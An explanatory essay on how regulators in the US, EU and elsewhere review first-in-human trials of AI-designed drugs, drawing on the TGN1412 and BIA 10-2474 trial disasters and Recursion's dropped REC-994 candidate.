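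About half of the holds involved manufacturing problems and slightly more than half involved problems with the clinical plan, with some applications having both. Sponsors had often left out documents showing what was in a batch of the drug, and seven applications lacked all or most of the manufacturing section. The clinical problems were mostly missing safeguards, such as a rule for when to stop dosing. Animal toxicology contributed to just under a third of the holds, usually because the sponsor had done too few studies or had done them badly. Reviewers had seen an effect in animals that ruled out dosing people in only about a third of the toxicology cases, or roughly 13 applications (1% of the year's total).

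Reviewers often find incomplete files and weak safety plans, but they rarely stop a drug because the animal results look too dangerous. Sponsors screen out many dangerous drugs themselves, partly because they expect a review, so the low number of drugs stopped for this reason doesn't mean the review is lax. We also can't tell from that number how many bad candidates got through.

More recent figures come mostly from the FDA's separate centre for biological products, such as vaccines and gene therapies. Its hold rate fell from 26% in the 2021 fiscal year to 8.4% in the first three quarters of 2024, according to RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024). Christopher Joneckis, an official at the centre, attributed the fall to earlier meetings with sponsors, better staff training and new internal procedures for imposing holds. Because of the new procedures,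 some of the fall may reflect a change in when the FDA uses holds, and not only better applications.

Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* reports that total holds at the drug centre reached 380 in the 2022 fiscal year, the most in twelve years. Because this is a count, it can't be compared directly with the 8.9% rate. None of these figures separates AI-designed drugs from the rest.

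The FDA can also reconsider evidence it has already seen. In March 2026, it partially halted a Phase 2 trial of PepGen's drug for myotonic dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Fierce Biotech's *PepGen hit with partial clinical hold, analyst blames 'understaffed FDA'* reports that the concern was a drop in blood pressure and temperature in mice. PepGen's leaders told analysts that the agency had had the mouse data since 2024 and had allowed an earlier trial at higher doses than the 10 mg/kg that patients in Britain and Canada were receiving.

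The analysts argued that the effect was specific to mice, which received faster infusions than people did. This account comes from the company, and the FDA may have had other reasons. Either way, the FDA's earlier permission had not settled how to interpret the mouse results.

### Written decisions in Europe

The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation requires a decision on each application, whereas a US trial can go ahead if the FDA doesn't object. A sponsor files one application through a shared online system and lists every member state where it wants to run the trial. One country leads the assessment of the science, which includes the drug's quality, the animal evidence and the balance of risks and expected benefits. Each country then assesses local matters, such as consent forms, recruitment, payments and whether the hospitals are suitable. Ethics committees take part in the same procedure,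 and a country must refuse the trial if its ethics committee issues a negative opinion that applies to the whole country.

The process takes up to about 60 days if nobody has questions. Questions can extend it to 106 days, or longer for some complex biological products. The lead country must give a written scientific conclusion that the trial is acceptable, acceptable with conditions or unacceptable. If another country then misses its deadline to announce a decision, the lead country's conclusion counts as that country's decision, so a missed deadline can't authorise a trial that has no written assessment.

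The EU assessment also covers more than the FDA's Phase 1 review. Even for a first-in-human trial, assessors consider whether the study is relevant and its data will be reliable. For the kidney pill, that would give them a clearer reason to ask whether the enzyme matters in people. But they would still be working from the sponsor's file, so a well-written account of a mistaken target could satisfy them too.

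China also accepts silence, though after a longer review than the FDA's, while Australia asks for less than the US does, as an article in Clinical Leader (2026) describes:

| | What the national regulator does before a first dose | What happens if it says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Assesses the application and reaches a written conclusion | A late country is bound by the lead country's scientific conclusion |
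| United States | Reviews the IND for thirty days | The trial may begin |
| China | Reviews the application for 60 working days | The trial may begin |
| Australia, notification route | Receives a notice but doesn't review the protocol | Silence has no role |

The first people to take rentosertib were volunteers in Australia. If Insilico used the notification route, as most sponsors of early trials there do, the ethics committee was the main outside check on that first dose.

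### Rules written for the AI

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI models that produce evidence for its decisions. The guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, gives sponsors seven steps for showing that a model is credible enough for a particular use. In one example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and the sponsor wants to use a model to predict which trial participants are at low risk, so that they can go home after a dose while the others stay in hospital.

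1. The sponsor defines the question, which here is who can safely go home.
2. It defines the context of use, meaning exactly what the model will do and what other evidence will inform the decision.
3. It assesses the risk, which depends on how much influence the model has and how serious a mistake would be.
4. It writes a plan for testing the model.
5. It carries out the plan.
6. It documents the results and any departures from the plan.
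7. It decides whether the model is adequate for that use.

The third step determines how demanding the remaining steps will be. If the model alone decides who goes home, a mistake could leave someone far from help during a dangerous reaction, so the sponsor would need strong evidence. The sponsor would need less evidence if a doctor also examined everyone and ordered a reliable blood test, because the model would have less influence on the decision. If the model fails the last step, the sponsor can add other evidence, test the model more rigorously, introduce safeguards, or abandon that use.

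This approach is sensible because the same model can be harmless in one role and dangerous in another. But the guidance excludes drug discovery, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *FDA unveils long-awaited guidance on AI use*. It also excludes AI that makes a company's operations more efficient without affecting patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

For the kidney pill, the guidance would not cover the model that designed the molecule, but it would cover a model whose predictions replaced a safety study. It is less clear whether it would cover a system that chose which safety studies to run. The system made that choice during discovery, but the choice shaped the evidence the FDA relies on, so a sponsor could argue either way.

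Sponsors can follow the FDA's guidance, but it isn't binding, so the agency can't enforce it like a regulation. The government's guidance database still listed it as a draft in July 2026.

The European Medicines Agency adopted a reflection paper on AI across the life of a medicine in September 2024. It treats drug discovery as low-risk, since poor performance there mainly hurts the sponsor. But if discovery results become part of the evidence a regulator reviews, the sponsor should apply the same principles as in non-clinical development. This is a better test because it depends on how the results are used, not when the company produced them. The paper is final, but it describes the agency's thinking and creates no new legal duties.

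The two agencies have also agreed on ten principles for good AI practice in drug development, which the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* dates to January 2026. They include defining a model's context of use, matching the checks to the risk, documenting the data and monitoring the model once it is in use. The FDA says developers "can consider" these principles. They make it easier for a company to prepare one set of records for both agencies, but they don't include criteria for when a reviewer should reject an AI system's work.

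Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems and models, along with their output, if developers built them and put them into service solely for scientific research and development. A system built only to design molecules would probably qualify, even at a company that hopes to profit from the results. It is less clear whether a general chatbot that chemists use for the same task would qualify, because nobody built it specifically for research. The exemption wouldn't cover software that a company later sold to hospitals for choosing patients' treatments.

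The exemption applies only to the AI Act. The drug still has to comply with medicines law, so the kidney pill's sponsor would need permission for the trial even if no regulator examined the system that designed the pill.

### Whether the molecule's origin should matter

Regulators have a good case for ignoring where a molecule came from. Chemists have found drugs in soil bacteria, plants and failed treatments for other diseases, and sometimes by accident. A molecule's safety doesn't depend on who or what designed it. If regulators demanded extra studies for AI-designed drugs, they would delay some safe drugs without a scientific reason and encourage companies not to disclose their software. They would also have to define "AI-designed", which would be difficult now that most chemists use some kind of predictive model.

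The regulations also limit how much damage a biased discovery system can do. Before most first-in-human trials, sponsors must run standard tests of the heart, breathing and nervous system, along with longer animal studies in which pathologists examine the organs. The system that designed the kidney pill can't cancel any of this testing by classing it as unnecessary.

But origin matters when the same system also chose the other experiments. Suppose that one candidate in five would cause a kind of harm that doesn't appear in rats and dogs, because their version of the enzyme works differently. A test on human cells could detect it. An independent toxicologist looking for harm picks a test that detects 80% of the harmful candidates. The discovery system doesn't account for the enzyme's second role and picks one that detects only 20%. For simplicity, assume that neither test flags a safe candidate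 as harmful.

Of 100 candidates, 20 are harmful. The toxicologist's test would clear 4 of those and all 80 safe ones, so a candidate that passes has about a 5% chance of being harmful. The system's test would clear 16 harmful ones and the same 80 safe ones, so a candidate that passes has about a 17% chance. Either way, the reviewer would see a clean result from a properly run experiment.

Human scientists also choose experiments likely to make a drug look good. In 1990, for example, Lendrem's colleagues wanted to avoid a toxicity study. But a company usually has chemists and biologists who know which experiments their colleagues suggested and dropped, and a regulator or a worried employee can ask them. If an AI system made those choices in a closed loop, its log may be the only record of them.

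I would therefore apply the same safety standard however the molecule was designed, but ask for the history of its experiments. A sponsor could list the tests the system proposed, the tests the company ran, and the tests whose results aren't in the application. The sponsor could also say which tests someone outside the discovery team chose. If the software keeps the kind of machine-readable record that Zhavoronkov and colleagues want, the list would take little work to produce. The FDA could request the list under its existing powers.

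### Software on both sides of the application

AI can also write much of the application. AutoIND, a tool from Weave Bio, drafts the summaries of animal and laboratory studies that reviewers read before they turn to the full reports. In a 2025 evaluation, it produced first drafts for two INDs in 3.7 and 2.6 hours, about 97% less time than the roughly 100 hours that experienced regulatory writers were estimated to need for each. The estimate was based on the writers' experience, and nobody timed them doing the same work.

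An assessor who did not know which drafts came from the software scored them at 69.6% and 77.9% for quality and found no critical errors, such as a wrong figure for the highest dose that caused no harm. The drafts were weakest in emphasis, concision and clarity, and expert writers still had to finish them, according to the evaluation.

Two applications are too few to show that critical errors are rare. If half of all such drafts contained one, a test of two would still find none a quarter of the time. The poor marks for emphasis may also be more serious than they sound, because a summary can report every number correctly and still put the dogs' liver damage in the middle of a long paragraph about body weight, where a reviewer could miss it.

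The source reports for the first IND ran to 18,870 pages. At two minutes a page, a person would need about 630 hours to check everything, far more than the 100 hours that drafting would have taken. Human writers don't read every page with equal care either. They start with the tables that tend to contain unfavorable results. A company that uses the time saved to have a toxicologist check those tables could end up with a better application than before. If it just files sooner, it has removed the person most likely to notice that two reports disagree.

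The FDA's reviewers have AI tools too. In June 2025 the agency introduced Elsa, a language-model assistant that can summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and help review trial protocols. CNN reported the following month that some employees had seen it invent studies or misrepresent real ones, and the agency's head of AI acknowledged that it could make things up. In December 2025 the FDA also gave its staff access to optional AI agents for longer tasks, including parts of its reviews.

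Joneckis said in 2024 that the biologics centre was using AI to sort applications and look for trends in side effects. He added that AI "does not replace human reviews", according to RAPS. The FDA still makes the decision, but a reviewer who reads a summary may decide differently from one who reads the data, even though both count as human review.

The risk is greater when both sides use similar software. If the sponsor's tool leaves a finding out of a summary, the reviewer's tool can't restore it by summarising that summary. If the finding is included but not prominent, both language models may treat it as unimportant. Reviewers can avoid this by starting from the tabulated animal data. For the kidney pill, someone at the FDA should look up the dogs' liver results and work out the safety margin before reading the sponsor's account of it. Reviewers can easily catch an invented study if they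 look for the original report, but a missing study is much harder to catch because they have no reference to check.

### The 2026 changes to early trials

US officials worry that companies are moving early trials abroad. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) launched *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan to keep more of this research in the country, and the FDA proposed its *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026) to get drugs to a first human dose sooner. In the pilot, a sponsor would work with an outside body that has expertise in first-in-human trials, such as a medical centre or contract research company. That body would advise on the toxicology, clinical plan and manufacturing, and the FDA would receive its recommendations as each part of the application is ready.

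*FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* (Wicks, 2026) explains that the pilot keeps the thirty-day review, which still starts only when the sponsor has submitted the complete IND, and that the main change comes before submission. A sponsor might show the FDA its plan for animal studies, get comments and revise the plan before running the studies. Under the normal process, it generally gets one formal meeting to cover everything.

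Earlier contact could help with AI-designed drugs in particular, because a reviewer who sees the plan before the experiments can ask for a test that the discovery system didn't propose. If the reviewer sees only the finished file, getting that test means stopping the trial. However, the FDA has said it intends to "stay true" to its early advice, which is fair to sponsors but may make it awkward for a reviewer who approved the plan to object to the results.

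The outside bodies' independence is a weaker point. They would both help the sponsor prepare the application and advise the FDA on it. Some may also run the ethics board that approves the trial or the clinic that conducts it. The FDA raised this problem when it asked for comments, and the final design includes conflict-of-interest requirements. But the agency expects sponsors to pay the outside bodies directly after the pilot, and a body that depends on those fees would have some reason to avoid a reputation for delaying its clients' drugs.

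In *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026), the National Center for Health Research opposed the plan as proposed but accepted that such collaboration could improve applications. *Pharmaceutical groups raise questions about FDA’s expedited IND pilot* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that drug companies' trade groups wanted clearer guidance on what the outside bodies would do. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer official, told BioSpace in *Biotech leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA’s Trialblazer rolls out* that most delays occur at the hospitals and clinics that run trials rather than at the FDA. If she is right, the pilot's help with contracts and ethics review may save more time than its changes to the science.

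The FDA (2026) announced the final design on 15 September and expects to choose eight to ten pairs of sponsors and outside bodies. Applications close on 30 October, and Mondaq's *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications* (2026) gives 18 December as the selection date. There are no results yet, and with so few participants it will be hard to tell whether the pilot affects safety. If 9% of ordinary applications are held, a group of ten would have about one hold on average and none about 39% of the time, so a pilot with no holds would be weak evidence that the outside advice had worked.

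The FDA's 2027 budget request proposed a faster alternative to the IND for some Phase 1 trials, with requirements based on risk, according to Mondaq's *FDA Explores Expediting Clinical Trials* (2026).

The FDA is also trying to reduce how much evidence sponsors submit. Karim Mikhail, who runs its biologics centre, argues in FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that companies send too much data because they fear a clinical hold. The agency has published clearer instructions on manufacturing data for Phase 1, which it says could save companies 6 to 12 months. Manufacturing problems contributed to about half of the holds in 2013, so clearer instructions could also prevent some holds. A shorter file is easier to review properly in thirty days, provided that the sponsor doesn't leave out data the reviewers need.

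Changes to the safety evidence matter more for AI-designed drugs. New draft guidance from the FDA describes how sponsors can use mathematical models of the body to choose a first dose. It is mainly for drugs that should start at the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect, a precaution regulators adopted after the TGN1412 trial. Building these models requires an account of what the target does in people, whether or not the models use AI. For the kidney pill, that account may have come from the discovery system.

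In September 2026 the agency also issued a rule that replaces references to animal testing in its regulations with the broader term "nonclinical". The rule doesn't lower the standard of evidence, and it will take effect unless serious objections force the FDA to withdraw it. It recognises newer methods, which the FDA says include AI-powered models and human cells grown on chips. Some of these may predict harm to humans better than tests on dogs do, and they would spare many animals. But a model trained on the same data as the discovery system might repeat that system's mistake about the enzyme, while a dog's liver would not. If a sponsor replaced an animal study with such a model, the FDA's draft guidance on AI would apply, and the agency's reviewers would have good reason to ask what data the two systems shared.

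## TGN1412 and BIA 10-2474: approved first-in-human trials that harmed volunteers

Regulators and ethics committees approved two first-in-human trials that seriously harmed volunteers. In London in 2006, six healthy men needed intensive care after one dose of the antibody TGN1412. In Rennes in 2016, one volunteer died and four others developed neurological symptoms after taking BIA 10-2474, a drug intended mainly for pain. People designed both drugs without modern AI. Official inquiries found that both trials had largely followed their approved plans, so rule-breaking alone doesn't explain the harm.

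### Why the monkeys came to no harm

T cells, the white blood cells that direct much of the immune response, normally need two signals to become active. One comes from a fragment of foreign material, and the other through CD28, a receptor on the cell's surface. TGN1412 stimulated CD28 so strongly that it could activate T cells without the first signal, as *Dynamics of a Cytokine Storm* explains.

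TeGenero, the developer, hoped to use the antibody to treat rheumatoid arthritis, in which the immune system attacks the joints, because mouse experiments suggested that it would mainly multiply regulatory T cells, which restrain other T cells. The company also hoped to use it against a form of leukaemia.

TGN1412 bound to CD28 in monkeys as well as in people, so monkeys seemed the right animals for the safety studies. They received 50 milligrams per kilogram for four consecutive weeks without apparent harm, according to the review *TGN1412*.

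In people, the antibody activated effector memory T cells, which released large amounts of cytokines, the chemical signals that drive inflammation. According to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*, the same type of cell in those monkeys doesn't carry CD28, which nobody knew in 2006. The monkey test that the antibody had passed therefore could not have detected the danger.

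This was only partly a gap in knowledge. Scientists already knew that antibodies of this kind could make T cells multiply and release cytokines, and TeGenero had chosen TGN1412 for the strength of its signal, as *Living in LALA land?* points out. A reviewer who knew this had reason to want a very low first dose, even though the monkeys looked healthy.

### Two ways to calculate a first dose

TeGenero set the starting dose by working down from the highest dose that had caused no observed harm in animals, the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL). The alternative is to work up from the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect in people, the minimum anticipated biological effect level (MABEL). *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, a set of slides by Jennifer Sims of AstraZeneca, applies both methods to TGN1412.

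The first calculation starts with the 50 mg/kg that the monkeys tolerated. Adjusting for the difference in body size gives an equivalent human dose of about 16 mg/kg. The usual safety factor of ten would reduce that to 1.6 mg/kg. TeGenero instead used a factor of 160, which gave an apparently very cautious dose of 0.1 mg/kg, 500 times less than the monkeys received.

The second calculation asks how many CD28 receptors that dose would occupy. For a 70-kilogram man, 0.1 mg/kg is 7 milligrams. Dissolved in about 2.5 litres of plasma, it gives a concentration of 18.7 nanomolar. TGN1412 occupies half of the receptors at 1.88 nanomolar, a value called Kd. When there is plenty of drug, the share of receptors occupied is roughly:

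concentration ÷ (concentration + Kd) = 18.7 ÷ (18.7 + 1.88) ≈ 91%

For a drug that blocks a receptor, 90% might be a reasonable place to start. TGN1412 switched its receptor on, so the first dose could be expected to produce close to its full effect. Sims suggests aiming for 10% or less, which means about 0.001 mg/kg. She also made an estimate from human T cells in a dish, using the mouse antibody from which TGN1412 was derived, and got about 0.003 mg/kg. Taking the lower figure gives this comparison:

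| | Based on the highest harmless dose in monkeys | Based on the lowest dose expected to have an effect |
|---|---|---|
| First dose | 0.1 mg/kg | 0.001 mg/kg |
| Amount for a 70 kg man | 7 mg | 0.07 mg |
| CD28 receptors occupied | About 90% | Under 10% |

The volunteers received a hundred times the dose that the second method supports.

Sims made this calculation after the accident, when the right answer was already known. The T-cell estimate could also have gone wrong in 2006. Scientists who later studied TGN1412 for the official expert group found that it provoked human blood cells only when presented in a suitable way, for example fixed to a plastic surface. A company that just added it to a dish of cells might have seen little reaction and chosen too high a dose. The receptor calculation did not depend on that experiment, because it needed only the strength of binding and some basic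 facts about human blood.

A lower starting dose doesn't make a trial safe by itself, because the researchers will eventually raise the dose into the active range. Starting at 0.001 mg/kg and doubling each time, they would have needed about seven steps to reach 0.1 mg/kg, with several chances to notice a fever or a rise in cytokines before anyone became dangerously ill.

### Six men at about the same time

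On 13 March 2006, the clinic injected the six men roughly ten minutes apart. *Cancer immunotherapy trials* reports that all of them developed a cytokine storm and were in intensive care within 12 to 16 hours. Their organs began to fail, and surgeons had to amputate fingers and toes, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Duff reports on clinical trial safety* (2006). All six survived.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) investigated the trial and found that the clinic had followed the protocol and given the correct dose, and that the drug was not contaminated. The BMJ's *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design* notes that the agency's report did not comment on whether the clinic should have dosed one volunteer at a time. That omission is hard to defend, since the MHRA had approved the trial, including its dosing plan.

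The government also appointed an independent group under Gordon Duff, a professor of medicine. The group attributed the injuries to the drug's effect on its intended target. For trials of this kind, it recommended giving the first dose to one person and waiting long enough for any reaction to develop, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. If the London clinic had waited a day after the first dose, TGN1412 would probably have injured one man instead of six. Reviewers could have caught this fault in the trial's design without knowing anything about monkey T cells.

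The choice of healthy volunteers was harder to judge. TeGenero expected them to tolerate an immune drug better than patients would, and illness or other medicines would not confuse their results. Duff's group thought patients might sometimes be the better choice for drugs that affect the immune system. Patients have some prospect of benefit, but may be less able to survive a reaction like this one.

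### A familiar type of drug

The Portuguese company Bial developed BIA 10-2474, which blocks an enzyme called FAAH. This enzyme breaks down anandamide, a substance in the body that acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. Companies had already developed about ten other FAAH inhibitors. Several had failed because they didn't work well enough, but none had caused this kind of harm. Bial did not consider its drug high-risk, and the French medicines regulator, ANSM, agreed.

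The other drugs' good record was reassuring only if BIA 10-2474 acted like them. ANSM appointed an outside expert committee to investigate, whose *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016) describes the drug as unusually unselective. It inhibited other enzymes at 50 to 100 times the concentration needed to inhibit FAAH, compared with about 14,000 times for a similar Pfizer drug. Bial had tested it against only three of the roughly 300 other enzymes in FAAH's family. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that US and European regulators later concluded that the injuries came from effects on unintended targets specific to this drug.

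ANSM's reviewers had rightly asked about other enzymes before they approved the trial. Bial sent more data, which satisfied them, but the data covered too few enzymes to resolve the concern.

The animal studies are harder to interpret. Bial used four species, which is more than regulators require. Three rodents on very high doses had brain damage, and researchers had to put down two dogs and several monkeys. The committee concluded that none of this should have ruled out a human trial. It also cautioned that after an accident, investigators can nearly always find something in the animal data that looks like a warning. That is fair, and the dogs' main problem was in their lungs. But the committee also found that the drug was less safe overall in animals than earlier FAAH inhibitors. A more recent review, *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, reports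 unsteadiness and weakness in animals even below toxic doses.

### From 0.25 to 50 milligrams

The first volunteers given BIA 10-2474 took a single dose of 0.25 milligrams, about 1/400 of the maximum that the animal studies seemed to allow. Later groups took single doses of up to 100 milligrams with no serious reactions. Other groups then took the drug daily for ten days, at 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 milligrams, also without serious reactions. The next group, which began on 6 January 2016, took 50 milligrams a day. Each group had eight people, two of them on a placebo.

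Based on the animal results, Bial could expect that completely blocking FAAH in people would take between 10 and 40 milligrams, but blood samples from the volunteers showed almost complete blocking at 5 milligrams. Higher doses could add little effect on FAAH while increasing effects on unintended targets. ANSM's committee thought it would have been logical to revise the plan once these data arrived, as other companies had done with their FAAH inhibitors. Bial and Biotrial, the company running the trial, kept to a plan that went up to 100 milligrams.

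The companies also made the largest dose increase of the repeated-dose trial near the top of the dose range. Until then they had doubled the dose each time, but they went from 20 to 50 milligrams, two and a half times as much. Two French government inspectors, d'Autume and Duhamel (2016), found in *Enquête sur des incidents graves* that the companies made this decision without data on how the drug had behaved in the bodies of the 20-milligram group. The protocol allowed them to rely on data from the 10-milligram group instead.

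The missing data mattered because the drug was starting to build up. After a single dose of 100 milligrams, the amount in the blood halved about every 10 hours. At that rate, about 19% of a dose is left after a day, and daily dosing raises the peak to only 1.2 times that of the first dose. If halving took 24 hours, for example, half of each dose would remain after a day, and the peak would eventually double. The committee found signs that some people on 50 milligrams were clearing the drug more slowly than the earlier results predicted. At 20 milligrams, total exposure was already rising faster than the dose. Nineteen days passed between the last 20-milligram dose and the first 50-milligram one, so waiting a little longer for the analysis would have delayed Bial's trial only slightly.

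### The morning of 11 January

On Sunday 10 January, the fifth day of dosing, one of the volunteers taking 50 milligrams became ill. Doctors at the clinic saw him four times and sent him to hospital that evening. His condition worsened early the next morning. At eight o'clock, Biotrial's staff gave the others their sixth dose without first asking how he was, although the hospital was less than a kilometre away.

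D'Autume and Duhamel call this a major failing and identify two more. French law required Biotrial to tell the remaining volunteers what had happened and ask whether they still wanted to take part, but it did neither. Bial and Biotrial agreed to suspend dosing that Monday afternoon, but ANSM did not hear about it until Thursday.

The two inquiries disagree about whether Biotrial recognised that the drug might have caused the man's illness. ANSM's committee inferred that it had not, because it went on to give the sixth dose. D'Autume and Duhamel write that Biotrial had recognised a possible link when the man went to hospital. Their account is probably more reliable, because they interviewed the staff and examined the medical records. It is also worse for Biotrial, because it means the company gave the sixth dose despite recognising a possible link.

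The protocol required the staff to stop raising the dose if at least half of a group had severe reactions, meaning reactions that prevented normal daily activities. It had no limit for serious reactions, meaning those that endanger life or put someone in hospital, and no rule for stopping partway through a group. One man's hospitalisation therefore did not stop the trial automatically. The staff could still have paused it, and the volunteers could have refused the next capsule if anyone had told them about him.

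The first man died. Four of the other five people taking the drug developed symptoms, and two of them still had problems with memory or coordination when they left hospital. It is unclear how much the sixth dose contributed to these symptoms, because all of them had already taken five doses. Biotrial should still have paused the trial, since it could not have known that morning whether another dose was safe.

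### The safeguards that followed

After TGN1412, regulators concentrated on the first dose and the first person to receive it. In 2006 guidance, French regulators asked sponsors to limit how many volunteers took a new drug at once. In a 2007 guideline, European regulators described which drugs were high-risk and asked sponsors to justify giving them to several people at once. Duff's group had also wanted regulators to consult independent experts before approving high-risk trials, and companies to share information about unpublished trials and the reactions in them, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Trial catastrophe lends impetus*.

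These precautions depended on someone recognising the risk. Because Bial and ANSM did not class BIA 10-2474 as high-risk, the strictest ones did not apply, and Bial was allowed to base its first dose on the NOAEL. D'Autume and Duhamel also found that ANSM had assessed the trial on an outdated form. The current form would have required reviewers to comment on the level of risk and on the intervals between volunteers. Neither ANSM nor the ethics committee commented on how quickly the dose would rise.

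After the Rennes trial, the French health ministry adopted all 19 of the inspectors' recommendations. The European Medicines Agency revised its guideline in 2017 to cover later groups and repeated doses as well as the first dose. Sponsors should now justify the highest dose they plan to give, use results from earlier volunteers when choosing the next dose, and set stopping rules that a single serious reaction can trigger if the drug may have caused it.

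The main lesson of TGN1412 was to dose one person a day ahead of the rest, but this would not have helped in Rennes, where symptoms took five days to appear. A rule to stop dosing after one serious reaction would have prevented the sixth dose. A maximum dose based on the drug's effect on FAAH would probably have helped most, because nobody would have taken 50 milligrams.

### What an ethics committee can see

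The investigator's brochure that reviewers received for the Rennes trial was faulty. Bial had compared BIA 10-2474 in mice with gabapentin, an existing treatment for nerve pain. On the researchers' measure, the highest dose of Bial's drug reduced signs of pain by 41%, compared with 76% for gabapentin. The brochure's chart of this experiment omitted the gabapentin column.

ANSM's committee also found copying and translation errors elsewhere in the brochure, so the omission may have been careless rather than deliberate. The missing information concerned the drug's benefit and would not have revealed the danger to the brain. But an ethics committee must weigh risks against expected benefits, and a new painkiller that works less well than an old one gives people less reason to accept the risks of testing it.

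*Preclinical efficacy studies in investigator brochures* (Wieschowski, Chin and colleagues, 2018) examined how common such gaps are in 109 brochures that ethics committees at three German medical faculties had approved for Phase 1 and Phase 2 trials between 2010 and 2016. The brochures described 708 animal studies of whether the drugs worked. Only 4% of those studies were described as randomised, meaning that chance decided which animals received the drug. None was described as blinded, so readers could not tell whether the people measuring the results knew which animals had been treated. Only 6% of the studies reported no effect.

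Even if every drug worked, the brochures should have included more negative results. If each study had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, which is optimistic for the typical group of eight animals, about 136 of the 679 studies with a clear result should have found nothing. The brochures included only 43 such studies. Many results were described only in words, so the comparison is rough, but it supports the suspicion raised in the paper that sponsors left out negative studies or designed studies in ways that favoured positive results.

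A brochure that doesn't mention randomisation may still describe a randomised study. Wieschowski and colleagues could check this for 80 of the studies, because researchers had also published them in journals:

| Detail reported | In the brochure | In the journal article on the same study |
|---|---|---|
| Number of animals | 10% | 91% |
| Control group | 38% | 98% |
| Randomisation | 1% | 28% |
| Blinded measurement of results | 0% | 5% |

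The sponsors had therefore left out details that were already public. For the other 89% of the studies, the brochures cited no published report that a committee member could check. The journal articles also show that many of the experiments were themselves weak, or at least poorly described in the original reports.

The sample is limited to three committees that agreed to give access, and only seven of the brochures were for first-in-human trials. Those seven reported randomisation for 4 of their 30 studies and blinding for none. The analysis also excluded toxicology studies, which usually follow stricter rules, so it is better evidence of how committees judge a drug's promise than of how they judge its dangers.

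According to *Ethics of Early Clinical Trials of Bio-Artificial Organs*, regulators tend to let ethics committees decide whether a trial's risks are reasonable for its expected benefits, and the committees have little guidance on how promising a drug should be. D'Autume and Duhamel suggest that companies at this stage rarely give authorities more data than they must, partly to protect trade secrets and partly because extra information leads to questions that delay approval.

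### What applies to AI-designed drugs

An AI system that looks for new targets will often choose ones that nobody has compared in detail between animals and people. Neither the system nor the reviewers can account for a difference that no one has measured. A dose based on the MABEL offers some protection, but it depends on estimates of how strongly the drug binds and how much binding has an effect. ANSM's committee calculated that people were at least ten times as sensitive to BIA 10-2474 as the animal data had implied. A similar error in a MABEL calculation could make the first dose ten times too high. The NOAEL depends less on assumptions about how the drug works, so sponsors should calculate both and start from the lower dose.

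BIA 10-2474 shows that a familiar target can also mislead reviewers. A new FAAH inhibitor designed by software may also block enzymes that no earlier drug affected. AI could make trials safer by predicting binding to hundreds of proteins, which takes little compute, so that a laboratory can test the most likely ones. Insilico had rentosertib tested against 430 kinases, a far broader check than Bial's, although it would not reveal effects on other kinds of protein.

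Selective evidence will probably remain a problem whether a person or a language model writes the brochure. A model trained on brochures like the German ones could also omit group sizes and negative results. Wieschowski and colleagues recommend that sponsors state whether a brochure includes all the animal evidence and, if not, how they chose what to include.

The two accidents are famous because they were exceptional, and d'Autume and Duhamel found that the published evidence suggests very low risks in first-in-human trials generally. The accidents therefore can't be used to estimate how often AI-designed drugs will injure people. Several of the worst decisions were also unrelated to the molecule's design. TeGenero could have left more time between volunteers, Bial could have waited for the 20-milligram results, and Biotrial could have telephoned the hospital.

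## REC-994: a candidate that entered trials and was dropped

Accidents like those in London and Rennes are rare. Much more often, a drug reaches patients, does little harm and turns out not to work. REC-994 seems to be one of these drugs. Recursion, a Utah company that uses AI to look for drugs, tested it for a disease of the brain's blood vessels and dropped it in 2025.

### From 2,100 compounds to two

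In cerebral cavernous malformation (CCM), clusters of small blood vessels in the brain or spinal cord become enlarged and can bleed. They can cause headaches, seizures and strokes, and no approved drug treats them. Some patients inherit the disease, usually through a fault in CCM2 or one of two other genes.

Gibson, Zhu and colleagues (2015), in *Strategy for identifying repurposed drugs for the treatment of cerebral cavernous malformation*, screened 2,100 known drugs and other active compounds on human blood vessel cells deficient in CCM2. An automated system imaged the treated cells, and machine-learning software used the cells' structure to pick out promising compounds. The researchers then tested whether those compounds made the cells more stable, reduced leakage from blood vessels in the skin of mice without the gene, and finally reduced the number or size of the mice's lesions. Two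 compounds, vitamin D3 and tempol, did well enough for further study, and each reduced the lesions by about half. Tempol neutralises superoxide, a reactive form of oxygen.

REC-994 is tempol, according to the review *Cerebral cavernous malformations*. Chemists had known the molecule for decades, so the software didn't design it. The software helped with the first of four steps in narrowing down a list of compounds, and the other steps relied on experiments on cells and mice. People chose the disease, the gene and the list. They also chose to develop tempol over the other remaining compound, though the mouse results gave them little reason to prefer it.

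Chris Gibson, the study's first author, became Recursion's chief executive. The company attributes the finding to the earliest version of its technology, so the drug's failure is weak evidence about its current software.

Reviewers could have noticed one limitation of the screen without knowing any machine learning. Its cells and mice lacked the gene CCM2, but only some patients have the hereditary form of CCM, and Recursion later enrolled a broad group. Tempol could help cells that lack CCM2 without helping patients whose lesions have another cause.

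### Twelve months of treatment

Recursion finished testing REC-994 in healthy volunteers in late 2020. These Phase 1 trials could show whether people tolerated the drug, but not whether it shrank lesions, because the volunteers had none.

The Phase 2 trial, called SYCAMORE, enrolled its first patient in March 2022 and eventually enrolled 62. The researchers randomly assigned them to take 200 milligrams a day, 400 milligrams a day or a placebo for 12 months, and neither the patients nor the study staff knew who was taking what. The trial's main goal was to assess safety, and it was too small to establish whether the drug worked.

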